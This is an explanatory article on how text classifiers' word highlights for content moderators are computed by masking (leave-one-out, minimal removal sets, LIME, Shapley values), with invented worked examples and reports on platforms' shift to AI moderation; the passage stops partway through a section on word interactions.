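# Word highlights from text classifiers: how masking produces them and whether they help moderators

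## What is a word highlight, and who reads it?

A word highlight is a coloured mark on certain words of a text that shows a human reader which words led a text classifier to its judgement. A text classifier is software that sorts pieces of writing into classes, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Social media companies and newspapers with comment sections run classifiers on what their users post, because users write far more than any staff could read. When a classifier flags a post as a likely breach of the rules, a human moderator may have to decide what happens to it. Designers add highlights to the moderator's screen in the hope that the moderator will work faster, catch more of the classifier's mistakes, or have to read less of an upsetting text.

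### From score to decision

An invented comment under a local news story might read, "You people are a plague on this town." A small program first cuts the comment into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A common word such as "town" is usually one token, while a rarer word may be two or three. The classifier then uses the tokens to compute a classifier score, a number between 0 and 1 for a given class. This comment might get 0.86 for "toxic". The score is roughly a degree of confidence that the comment belongs with the training examples that people labelled as toxic. It does not measure how nasty the comment is, and even as a degree of confidence it can be badly off.

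The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the system flags the comment, which scored 0.86. Large platforms tend to use more than one threshold. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems may remove a post automatically when it is nearly certain to break a rule, and they rank less certain cases for human review. The ranking considers how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that each reviewer then works through a queue of posts and can pass hard ones to specialists. So the comment at 0.86 would probably wait in a queue, while a comment at 0.99 might be removed before any employee saw it.

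The reviewer reads the comment and decides whether it breaks the rule. "You people" might mean an ethnic group or the parking wardens. The reviewer can't tell which from the score and may need to read the rest of the thread.

A classifier's errors are either false positives, which are harmless posts it flags, or false negatives, which are harmful posts it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones. Reviewers can correct a false positive if it reaches their queue, but they seldom see a false negative unless a user reports it.

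False positives are a small share of all content but a larger share of removals. According to Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, quoted by Social Media Today, the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram for breaking its rules, and less than 0.1% by mistake. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so almost one removal in ten on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram could have been wrong. In the following quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. None of these figures covers false negatives, and a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its classifiers have not improved.

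### What the marked words mean

When a reviewer sees "plague" highlighted in yellow, the highlight is meant to show that the word raised the classifier's score. A common way to find out is to remove the word and see how far the score drops. The highlight doesn't mean that the word is offensive or that the comment breaks a rule. Someone who writes "he called my family a plague" is reporting abuse, but the word may well raise the score of that comment too. The highlight would then be correct even though the post is acceptable.

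One person may use a racial slur as an attack and another as a form of self-empowerment, so Meta sometimes gives its reviewers extra information about such words. A highlight on the slur could be accurate in both posts even though only one of them breaks the rule. A post that uses sarcasm or coded language can also break a rule without containing any word that people would think to highlight.

Some highlighted words on a moderator's screen do not come from a classifier. One tool that Meta lists for its reviewers highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, depending on the region where the content is reviewed. Meta does not explain how the tool picks its words, but the description fits a list for each region better than a calculation from a classifier's score. A highlight from a list means that the word is on the list, while one from a classifier means that the word changed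 the score. The two can look identical on the screen, so a reviewer who does not know which kind they are seeing may draw the wrong conclusion.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

People who call a highlight "good" can mean that it is faithful, plausible or useful. A faithful highlight shows what the classifier relied on. A plausible one marks the words a person would have marked. A useful one helps reviewers make better decisions than they would without it, or equally good decisions in less time or with less distress.

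A highlight can easily have one of these three properties without another. Imagine a classifier that treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity because the word appeared mostly in abusive posts in its training data, a known fault of such systems. A user writes, "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup when the heating failed." The classifier gives this a score of 0.84 and flags it. Without "Muslim", the score would be 0.10, so a highlight on that word is faithful. But it is implausible, because nobody asked to mark the toxic words in that sentence would mark any.

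The same classifier also flags the post "Muslims are a plague on this town." It again relies mostly on the word "Muslims", and would have flagged the post without "plague". If the highlight falls on "plague", it looks right but is unfaithful. The reviewer correctly removes the post, but ends up trusting the classifier more than it deserves.

It is unclear whether either highlight is useful. A reviewer of the soup post might quickly see that only the name of a group triggered the flag, and overrule it. A tired reviewer with hundreds of posts left might instead take the highlight as a warning and remove the post. Learning which reaction is more common requires observing reviewers.

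Each property needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether a highlight is faithful, researchers alter the text and run the classifier again, which they can do without human judgement. To test whether it is plausible, they ask people to mark the words themselves and compare those marks with the highlight, regardless of how the classifier works. To test whether it is useful, they give reviewers posts with and without highlights and compare their decisions. A good result on one test does not establish the other two properties, though it can be tempting to assume so, especially when a highlight looks sensible.

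### Who reviews text in late 2026

Professional moderators apply a platform's rules for a living, whereas the crowd workers whom researchers hire online for an experiment may never have seen the rules before. Meta said in 2024 that its reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a copy of the review system. Many are not Meta's own employees. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) noted that the company has paid moderators from outside firms such as Accenture.

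The number of human moderators is falling. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and automated detection accounted for more than 97% of them, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The share for written comments may differ. The company announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Further cuts in mid-2026 reached Singapore and, by media accounts, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August that dismissals in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of people, while the platforms turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere.

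Meta has explained its plans in the most detail. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more of its rule enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg reported that the new tools are built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can process a written policy and a post together. Meta promised to switch only where the new systems had consistently outperformed its current methods. It reported that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older systems covered around 80 languages.

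The change has moved faster than "the next few years" might suggest. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models have already taken over roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta wants to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. These figures are shares of the reviewing work, not of the staff.

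After the March announcement, Meta said that its new systems make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they enforce the rules, and find 10% more actual violations. The 13% is relative. If human reviewers got 100 decisions wrong in a batch of posts, the systems would get 87 wrong, which is a real but modest improvement. The figure also depends on who decides the right answer. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the system act. If the 13% rests on the same comparison, the systems agree with those experienced reviewers more often than the average reviewer does.

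Several Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account, which Aisha Down reported on November 25, 2026. They called the change a mess and said the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly take down posts. They also said users now find it harder to get these errors corrected. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays these complaints and Meta's reply, in which the company repeated the 13% figure and pointed to users' right to appeal.

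Accounts of the staff cuts differ. Harrison Dupré describes teams left with two-thirds or half of their former staff. The Guardian, as quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, cites an employee who spoke of "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds. That would leave the worst-hit teams with only a third of their people. Neither account gives a total for moderators. The roughly 8,000 layoffs reported in Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) are across the whole company, about a tenth of its workforce.

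Meta and its employees could both be right. An average over all decisions mostly reflects the most common cases, so it can look good when a system does very well on English scams and spam but badly on satire in a language with few speakers. Employees who handle complaints see the failures but not the millions of routine decisions that went well. Results for each language and type of rule would do much to settle the question, but the 13% figure isn't broken down that way.

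On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced a study of language models in moderation. It can draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The questions in the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) include how such models compare with the older arrangement of classifiers and human reviewers, which posts should go to a person, and how appeals should work. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the March plan because it could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers the worst material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

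### The work that stays with people

Unclear cases are the largest part of what remains. Meta's standard example is bullying, where the same words can be an insult or a joke between friends. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* said in 2022 that reviewers tend to decide better than the technology when it is ambiguous whether a rule applies. The new language models may have since changed which cases reviewers decide better, but Meta still reserves the most complex and consequential decisions for people.

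Users can appeal against any removal, but Meta specifically promises a human decision only at the final stage of appeals over disabled accounts. Reports from users do not automatically reach a person either. When Meta's technology can analyse a reported post, Meta lets it act or take no action without a reviewer.

A highlight serves a different purpose in each of these settings. An unclear post has usually scored in the middle range, and the highlight marks the words that pushed the score over the threshold. In an appeal against an automatic removal, the post scored very high, so a faithful highlight could reveal that the score depended on something it shouldn't, such as the name of a minority group. A post that only a user reported may have scored close to zero, which leaves little to highlight even if the post is vile.

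Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, and The Decoder reports that Meta's language models learn from past human decisions too. If a misleading highlight leads a reviewer to confirm a false positive, the harmless post goes into the training data as a violation, which can make the next classifier more likely to make the same mistake.

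## How does removing one word measure what it contributed?

The simplest way to choose which words to highlight is to test the effect of removing each one in turn, which researchers call leave-one-out.

### Score, mask, score again

The program runs the classifier on the whole comment and stores the score. It masks the first word, runs the classifier on what is left, and subtracts the new score from the stored one. Then it puts the word back and moves on to the next. The attribution score of word i is

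a_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where x is the text and f(x) is its classifier score. For "You people are a plague on this town", some of the results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Masked word | Score of the remaining text | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.86 | |
| people | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| a | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| plague | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| town | 0.89 | −0.03 |

The highlight would fall on "plague", and perhaps more faintly on "people". "Town" has a negative value because the comment scores slightly higher without it. That result applies only to this classifier and this sentence, and it doesn't show that "town" is a kind word. The values are not shares of the 0.86 and need not add up to it.

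An attribution score always measures a word's contribution to one class. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, use the same formula on reports of workplace accidents, which their system classifies by the kind of event, the source of the injury, its nature and the part of the body. They mark the influential words in a different colour for each of these four classifications, because a word that influences one may not influence another. A moderation system with separate scores for "threat" and "insult" would need two sets of highlights for the same post.

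A text of n words takes n + 1 runs, so the eight-word comment takes nine. How long they take depends on the classifier. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) timed several recent models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. One of the smaller ones took about 40 milliseconds per yes-or-no question, so a 100-word comment would take around four seconds. A chatbot-style model that wrote out its reasoning before answering took about 4.4 seconds per question, so the same comment would take more than seven minutes. The runs don't depend on each other's results, so a platform can spread them over several machines.

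### Choices that change the result

Two implementations of leave-one-out can produce different highlights because the formula leaves several choices open, including what, if anything, should replace the masked word and which scale to measure the fall in the classifier's score on.

Probabilities can't rise above 1, so a classifier that is already almost certain can lose much of its evidence while the probability hardly changes. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no such ceiling. Delaunay gives the example of a hospital note that contains two signs of an emergency. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in the log-odds would have lowered a probability of 0.70 to 0.30.

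Within one post, this choice does not change how the words rank when each is masked alone. Every comparison starts from the same full score, and the word whose masking leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds. The choice matters when a designer marks every word above a fixed cut-off or compares words from different posts. With a cut-off of 0.05 in probability, the emergency sign above would stay unmarked.

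Log-odds, however, exaggerate tiny changes in probability near 0 and 1. A drop from 0.9998 to 0.9990 counts as a fall of 1.6, nearly as much as losing the emergency sign. Delaunay limits this effect by treating any probability above 0.9999 as 0.9999 and any below 0.0001 as 0.0001. The choice of scale may matter most for classifiers with two classes, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explanations of a model's raw scores and of its probabilities become more alike as the number of classes grows, although it tested other attribution methods.

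Another problem is that models can split a word into several tokens, while readers expect to see whole words marked. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which one model splits into "ai", "lm" and "ents". The program can mask all three at once, or it can score each piece and combine the results. *More Than Words* averages the scores, whereas *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them. If the pieces scored 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, the word would get 0.11 by averaging and 0.33 by adding, which could easily decide whether it is highlighted. Adding makes sense in *Explaining News Bias Detection* because it uses SHAP, a method designed to produce scores that sum to a total. Leave-one-out scores don't have this property, and masking only the middle of "ailments" leaves fragments that no one would write.

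Masking the whole word at once looks like the better choice. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, for spoken commands, attributions agreed much better across different representations of the audio when the program masked whole words than when it scored smaller units and combined the scores afterwards. This may not carry over fully to written comments. In written text, Delaunay found little difference between scoring words and scoring pieces of words, with results on faithfulness tests within 0.03 of each other.

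If a comment contains "plague" twice, masking one occurrence leaves the other in place, and the score may barely fall. Masking both gives the word's total effect but can't show which occurrence mattered. LIME, a popular tool that masks many random combinations of words, has a setting that masks every instance of a word together, according to a comment in code that smbslt3 posted in *Excessive Duplicated Sentences in LIME Text Output*. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that when the classifier is a simple weighted sum of words, LIME's default version scores a word at roughly its weight in the classifier times its TF-IDF, a number that rises with how often the word occurs in the text and falls with how common it is elsewhere. So a slur that someone repeats five times gets one large score. That is probably what a moderator should see, unless one of the five is a quotation.

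### From passenger lists to film reviews

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed this idea in 2008, before the neural networks that now classify text, as a way to explain any classifier's prediction. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) summarises the method, which varies one input value, averages the new predictions, and subtracts that average from the original prediction.

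Štrumbelj and Kononenko's running example is a model that predicts who survived the Titanic from a passenger's sex, age group and class of travel. A program can't delete someone's sex from such a record, so it tries the possible values and averages the results. With text, it can drop the word. In both cases the program needs only the classifier's output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that people therefore don't have to learn a new kind of explanation each time a better model replaces the old one. This matters for moderators, because the classifier behind their highlights may change several times a year.

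In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) brought the method to neural networks that process language. They trained three networks on film-review sentences that people had labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Then they erased words and measured how the probability the networks assigned to the correct label changed.

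Their measure is a relative change in log-likelihood. Let L be −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. L is close to 0 when the network is confidently right and grows as p falls. The importance of a word is

(L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word

(The equation as printed has the opposite sign, but the paper's tables follow this version.) Dividing by the original L can reverse which of two words ranks higher. A word whose removal takes p from 0.99 to 0.95 gets an importance of 4.1, while one whose removal takes it from 0.50 to 0.10 gets only 2.3. Measured by the plain difference in probability, the second word would be ten times as important as the first.

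"Masterpiece" had the highest score in the most accurate of the three networks, at 104, but scored 3.3 in the simplest. "Greatest" scored 9.5, 5.6 and 0.7, from the most to the least accurate network. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the better networks focus more sharply on words that carry sentiment. That may be right, but a network that is more confident in its correct answers would have larger scores anyway, because it has a smaller L to divide by.

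A negative score means that the network did better without the word, which suggests that the word misled it. The lowest possible score is −1, and "revelatory" reached −0.90 in the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which people had labelled negative. This means that erasing the word removed 90% of L. If the network had given the correct label a probability of 0.10, erasing "revelatory" would raise it to 0.79.

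Li and colleagues grouped the misleading words by the cause of the error. "Revelatory" is a concession in an otherwise unfavourable review. "Shame" scored −0.84 in a review that praised a film for evoking shame, where the word describes the subject and is not a criticism. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83 although the sentence is a warm recommendation. Other words were misleading because the reviewer was being ironic or describing something that had not happened, such as "i should be enjoying this". A moderation classifier can make similar mistakes when someone reports an insult or jokes with a friend.

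The tool can't use this measure directly because it requires the correct label, which the moderator has yet to decide. Instead, the tool has to measure the change for the class the classifier chose, which reverses the sign of a word's score when the classifier is wrong. If a harmless post is flagged as toxic, the misleading word has a negative score for the correct label but a positive one for "toxic", so the moderator sees it highlighted like any other influential word.

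A negative score that looks strange can also be accurate. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) found that "terribly" received a negative score in a review that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". They then built 66 positive examples in which "terribly" came before a word of praise, and ranked the words in each, starting with the most negative. With ordinary leave-one-out, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68, so it was usually the most or second most negative word.

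Wallace and colleagues consider this a failure of the explanation and blame the classifier's probability, which can be very high even for meaningless text. They replaced it with a measure of how many of the most similar training examples belong to the predicted class. The average number of highlighted words fell from 5.8 to 3.7 in sentences of about 20 words, and "terribly" moved to an average rank of 7.9. The new highlights are more plausible, but the original network may have treated "terribly" as a bad sign, in which case the odd score accurately reflected what the network did.

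### The same subtraction on whole passages

In large lawsuits, companies must search their files for documents that the other side has a right to see. Lawyers call such documents responsive, and they use text classifiers to find them. A reviewer who opens a long document then has to look for the part that made it responsive. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, find that part by masking passages in place of words. They cut the document into overlapping snippets, remove one at a time, and calculate

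(score of document − score without snippet) / score of document

If the score rises without the snippet, the snippet's contribution is set to 0. The drop is measured as a fraction of the original score, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.20 (a half) counts twice as much as a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 (a quarter).

Mahoney and colleagues tested the method on a concluded case. Lawyers had sorted 688,294 documents by hand, found 41,739 responsive and marked a passage in each of those to justify the decision. The experiments used 23,791 of these, leaving out documents with very short or very long passages or passages that the program could not locate in the text. A snippet counted as correct if it overlapped the lawyer's passage by more than half the length of the shorter of the two. For comparison, they also had the classifier score each snippet on its own. For the documents that the classifier itself had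 found responsive, the table gives the share in which the top-ranked snippet, or at least one of the top five, was correct.

| Snippet length | Average snippets per document | Removal: top snippet | Removal: top five | Snippet alone: top snippet | Snippet alone: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 39 | 33.2% | 62.7% | 33.5% | 67.2% |
| 100 words | 20 | 41.3% | 73.0% | 42.2% | 76.7% |
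| 200 words | 10 | 54.2% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 86.7% |

Finding the right 50 words a third of the time, among 39 candidates, is far better than guessing. The 84.6% is less impressive than it looks, since five snippets out of ten make up about half of an average document. Mahoney and colleagues conclude that for at least a third of the documents, a lawyer would only need to read 50 words, but the lawyer would not know in advance which third. The test also measures only plausibility. When the top snippet misses the lawyer's passage, the classifier may have relied on something else.

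Removal was most useful on a document that the classifier had missed. Mahoney and colleagues trained a classifier to find messages about protecting manatees in the published emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One chain of emails scored 34.82 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. Without one snippet, its score fell to 2.92, a relative drop of 92%, and the snippet alone scored 86.95. The chain began with a protest against boat races in manatee habitat and then turned to administrative matters, which lowered its score. A moderation classifier could miss an abusive sentence in a long, otherwise ordinary post for the same reason.

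In most of the table's comparisons, removing the snippet did slightly worse than scoring it alone. Mahoney and colleagues suggest that some documents contain more than one responsive passage. If so, removing one leaves another that keeps the score up.

### When two words cover for each other

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already described this weakness using the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Hiding either value still gives 1, so masking one value at a time leads to the conclusion that neither value contributed to the result.

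Delaunay measured how often this happens in language models by planting the cause of a decision. The instructions told the model to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained a certain code word, such as "velvet". When there was one code word, leave-one-out ranked it first every time. When either of two code words was enough and the note contained both, the code words took only 71% of the top two places. Removing one of them left the probability at 0.97 or higher. When the rule required both words together, leave-one-out found them every time, because removing either one undid the decision.

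Ordinary insults can behave like the two code words. Take the comment "What a pathetic, disgusting answer", again with invented scores:

| Text that the classifier receives | Classifier score |
|---|---|
| What a pathetic, disgusting answer | 0.94 |
| without "pathetic" | 0.88 |
| without "disgusting" | 0.90 |
| without both | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives "pathetic" an attribution score of 0.06 and "disgusting" 0.04. Both look unimportant, and with a threshold of 0.80 the system would still flag the comment if only one of them were removed. Yet removing both lowers the score by 0.84. Using log-odds does not solve the problem, since the separate falls are about 0.8 and 0.6 while the joint fall is 4.9. When the program masks only one of the two words, the other is enough to keep the score high.

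## What if several words act together?

If either "pathetic" or "disgusting" is enough to keep a comment's score high, a program can detect this only by masking both at once, and it can't tell beforehand which words to mask together. A 40-word comment contains 780 pairs of words, 9,880 sets of three, and about 1.1 trillion possible selections of any size, so every practical method tests only a small fraction of them. Some methods then report a set of words, some report a number for each word, and the newest also report numbers for combinations.

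### The words that together keep the flag in place

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, looked for a set of words rather than a score for each. Their explanation of a decision is a minimal removal set, which has to meet two conditions:

- removing all the words in the set changes the classifier's decision
- removing only some of them does not.

With a threshold of 0.80, the set for "What a pathetic, disgusting answer" is "pathetic" and "disgusting", since the flag disappears only when both are removed. A set that also included "answer" would fail the second condition, because removing the two insults is enough to clear the flag.

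The set of highlighted words depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. If the platform raised its threshold to 0.89, removing "pathetic" alone would undo the flag, and "disgusting" would lose its highlight even though the comment and the classifier stayed the same.

Testing every set of words is impractical for a long text, since a page with 500 different words has about 255 billion sets of five. Martens and Provost's search starts with leave-one-out. It takes the word whose removal lowers the score most, tries removing it together with each of the other words, and keeps extending whichever set has lowered the score most so far. When a set changes the decision, the program records it and skips all larger sets that contain it. For the example comment, the search needs ten runs: one for the full text, five for the single words and four for the pairs that include "pathetic".

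This search can include an unnecessary word. Suppose a longer comment contains another word whose removal lowers the score by 0.07, slightly more than removing either insult does. The search would start from that word and might end with a set of three, although the two insults would have been enough. A final check can drop the extra word. Martens and Provost included such a check but never needed it in their experiments. They also proved that for a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, the first set the search finds is as small as possible. For other classifiers, a smaller set may exist.

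Martens and Provost took their case study from online advertising, where companies don't want their ads to appear beside objectionable material. A firm in that business supplied 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. They trained a linear classifier and a nonlinear one, in which a word's effect can depend on other words. The linear classifier was right on 96.2% of the test pages and the nonlinear one on 93.3%. They then searched the flagged pages for sets of up to 30 words.

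| | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pages for which the search found a set | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest set | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to find the first set | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear classifier took longer because each run was slower, not because the search tried more sets. These times come from a desktop computer from more than a decade ago.

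The results are encouraging for anyone who has to catch mistakes. On pages that the linear classifier had wrongly flagged, the search succeeded 90.3% of the time and needed to remove 9.2 words on average, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words on correctly flagged pages. Wrongly flagged pages probably tend to score only a little above the threshold, so fewer words need to be removed. One of them lost its flag when "searches" and "airline" were removed, and those two words would be nearly enough for a reviewer to recognise the mistake. Other sets of words exposed errors in the training data. One page that people had labelled harmless lost its flag only after more than 30 words were removed, including "porn", "nude" and "hardcore", so the label was almost certainly wrong.

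The search failed mostly on pages with so many explicit words that removing 30 of them still left the page above the threshold. Reviewers don't need help with such pages. Many pages had several equally short sets of words whose removal cleared the flag, about 12 on average for the linear classifier. One page lost its flag when "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" were removed, but removing "erotica" instead of "enter" worked just as well. A screen that shows one set gives a true reason for the flag, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for the only reason.

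Removal sets can explain why a classifier flagged a page, but they are much less suited to explaining why it didn't flag one. An unflagged page may contain nothing that the classifier treats as evidence, and then no removal will push its score over the threshold. The explanation is all the words the page lacks. Martens and Provost regard this as a separate problem, in which someone has to supply the information the classifier missed.

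The exception is a page where harmless words outweigh the incriminating ones, as they did in the manatee emails. Martens and Provost found removal sets for all 46 adult pages that their classifier had missed. The classifier labeled one of these pages "adult" once "watch" and "bikini" were removed, so those two words had counted toward a harmless label.

### LIME: a simple formula fitted to random masks

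A removal set doesn't show how much each word contributed. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, which masks many words at a time but still gives each word its own number. They reasoned that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply on texts very similar to the one being explained.

LIME first creates masked versions of the comment. As *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* explains, it draws at random how many different words to remove and then draws which ones. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes the procedure with 1,000 such versions. The classifier scores each one. LIME then looks for the numbers b that make this formula match the scores as well as possible:

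predicted score = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

Here z₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is masked, and so on for the other words. The number b₁ becomes the first word's attribution score. Versions that keep more of the original text count for more in the fit. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the standard method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors and discourages very large values of b.

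Since LIME draws the number of deletions at random, about a third of the versions of a 40-word comment lack both insults. LIME therefore captures the collapse in the score when both are missing, which leave-one-out misses. The effect of this collapse on the word values depends on how LIME weights the versions. As a simplified example, suppose that LIME masks only the two insults, which gives four versions, and uses no ridge penalty. If all four count equally, "pathetic" gets 0.43 and "disgusting" 0.41. If the two versions that lack one insult count half as much as the original, and the version that lacks both counts a tenth as much, the values drop to 0.21 and 0.19.

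The formula also fits badly in the second case, predicting 0.59 for the version without either insult, while the classifier gives 0.10. No choice of weights can fix this completely, because the formula adds up a separate contribution for each word, but the effect of each insult depends on whether the other is present.

Two runs of LIME on the same comment can differ because each draws its own random masks. A thousand masked versions are a tiny sample of the 1.1 trillion possible ones, so two samples will give slightly different values of b. If two words have scores as close as 0.21 and 0.19, their order may flip, and a word near the cut-off may be highlighted in one run but not the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned about this uncertainty early on, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite it. A designer can make the program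 reuse the same random masks so that reviewers always see the same highlight, but this hides the role of chance without reducing it. Using more masked versions reduces it but requires more runs of the classifier.

Masking already takes many runs of the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) counts 1,000 runs per text for LIME, even when it masks whole sentences and the text has only about 15 of them. The paper instead trains a substitute model that takes less computation. Training uses 20,000 runs of the original model, as many as LIME needs for 20 texts, and explanations after that need no more. A platform that reviews millions of posts would save a great many runs this way, but the highlights would show what matters to the substitute, and someone would have to retrain it whenever the classifier changed.

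### Shapley values: sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. In a text classifier, they divide the score among the words. The calculation starts with every word masked, restores the words one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in the score. That change depends on which words are already restored, so each word gets its average over all possible orders.

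For the two insults there are only two orders. (The other three words stay in place throughout.) If "pathetic" returns first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80. If it returns second, the score rises only from 0.88 to 0.94, a gain of 0.06. Its Shapley value is

(0.80 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.43

"Disgusting" gains 0.78 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes second, so it gets

(0.78 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.41

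The two values add up to 0.84, which is exactly the difference between 0.94 and 0.10. Leave-one-out had left most of that difference unexplained.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula. For word i in a text of n words, it is

φᵢ = Σ [f(T with i) − f(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, t)]

The sum runs over every selection T of the other words, t is the number of words in T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of selections of that size. The Banzhaf value, a related measure, gives every selection the same weight. The two measures agree when there are only two words, which is why LIME with equal weights also gave 0.43 and 0.41.

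The exact calculation needs the score of every possible selection of words, which means 32 runs for five words and more than a million for 20. Thies and colleagues computed exact values by brute force only for inputs of up to 25 parts. For longer inputs, programs estimate the values. One method shuffles the words, restores them one at a time in that order, records how the score changes at each step, and repeats with a new order. A hundred shuffles of a 40-word comment take about 3,900 runs. Another method, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approximate Shapley values. It gives more weight to versions in which very few or nearly all of the words are missing. Like LIME, both methods use random samples, so repeating them can give different results.

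Early versions struggled with documents. Martens and Provost wrote that Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method could handle about 200 variables and took hours to do so. For long texts, a program can save runs by masking larger pieces first. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that start with paragraphs, then move on to sentences and words. In a post of 300 words and 15 sentences, such a program could score the sentences and split only the two most influential into words, leaving perhaps 40 words to test instead of 300. However, it could miss a word that matters only in combination with something in a sentence it has already set aside.

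### What a single number per word leaves out

Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they don't record how the words produced the score. The comment "You are an animal" makes this clear. "Animal" is a harmless word that turns hostile next to "you". With invented scores, the comment compares with the earlier one like this:

| Words that remain | "pathetic" and "disgusting" | "animal" and "you" |
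|---|---|---|
| both | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| only the first | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| only the second | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

"Animal" adds 0.06 if it returns first and 0.80 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 0.43. "You" gets 0.41. "Pathetic" and "disgusting" have the same values, but either of them is enough to get the first comment flagged, while the second is flagged only when "you" and "animal" are both present. A reviewer who saw "animal" highlighted with 0.43 might suspect that the classifier flags posts about pets, even though the word barely matters without "you".

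Minimal removal sets do distinguish the two comments. The first has one set of two words, while the second has two sets of one word each, since removing either "animal" or "you" undoes the flag. Leave-one-out also distinguishes them, with scores of 0.06 and 0.04 for the two words in the first comment and 0.80 and 0.78 for those in the second.

Negation causes a different problem. Suppose "He is not an idiot" scores 0.20. Without "not" it scores 0.90, and without "idiot" it scores 0.05, whether "not" is kept or removed. The Shapley value of "idiot" is then 0.50 and that of "not" is −0.35. Here "not" does nothing by itself and only cancels most of the effect of "idiot", but someone might conclude from its negative value that the classifier treats it as a friendly word. Kang and colleagues give a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single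 words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, and a reader has to guess that the classifier treated them as a pair.

A separate number for the pair can express this. It compares the effect of the two words together with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = f(both) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither)

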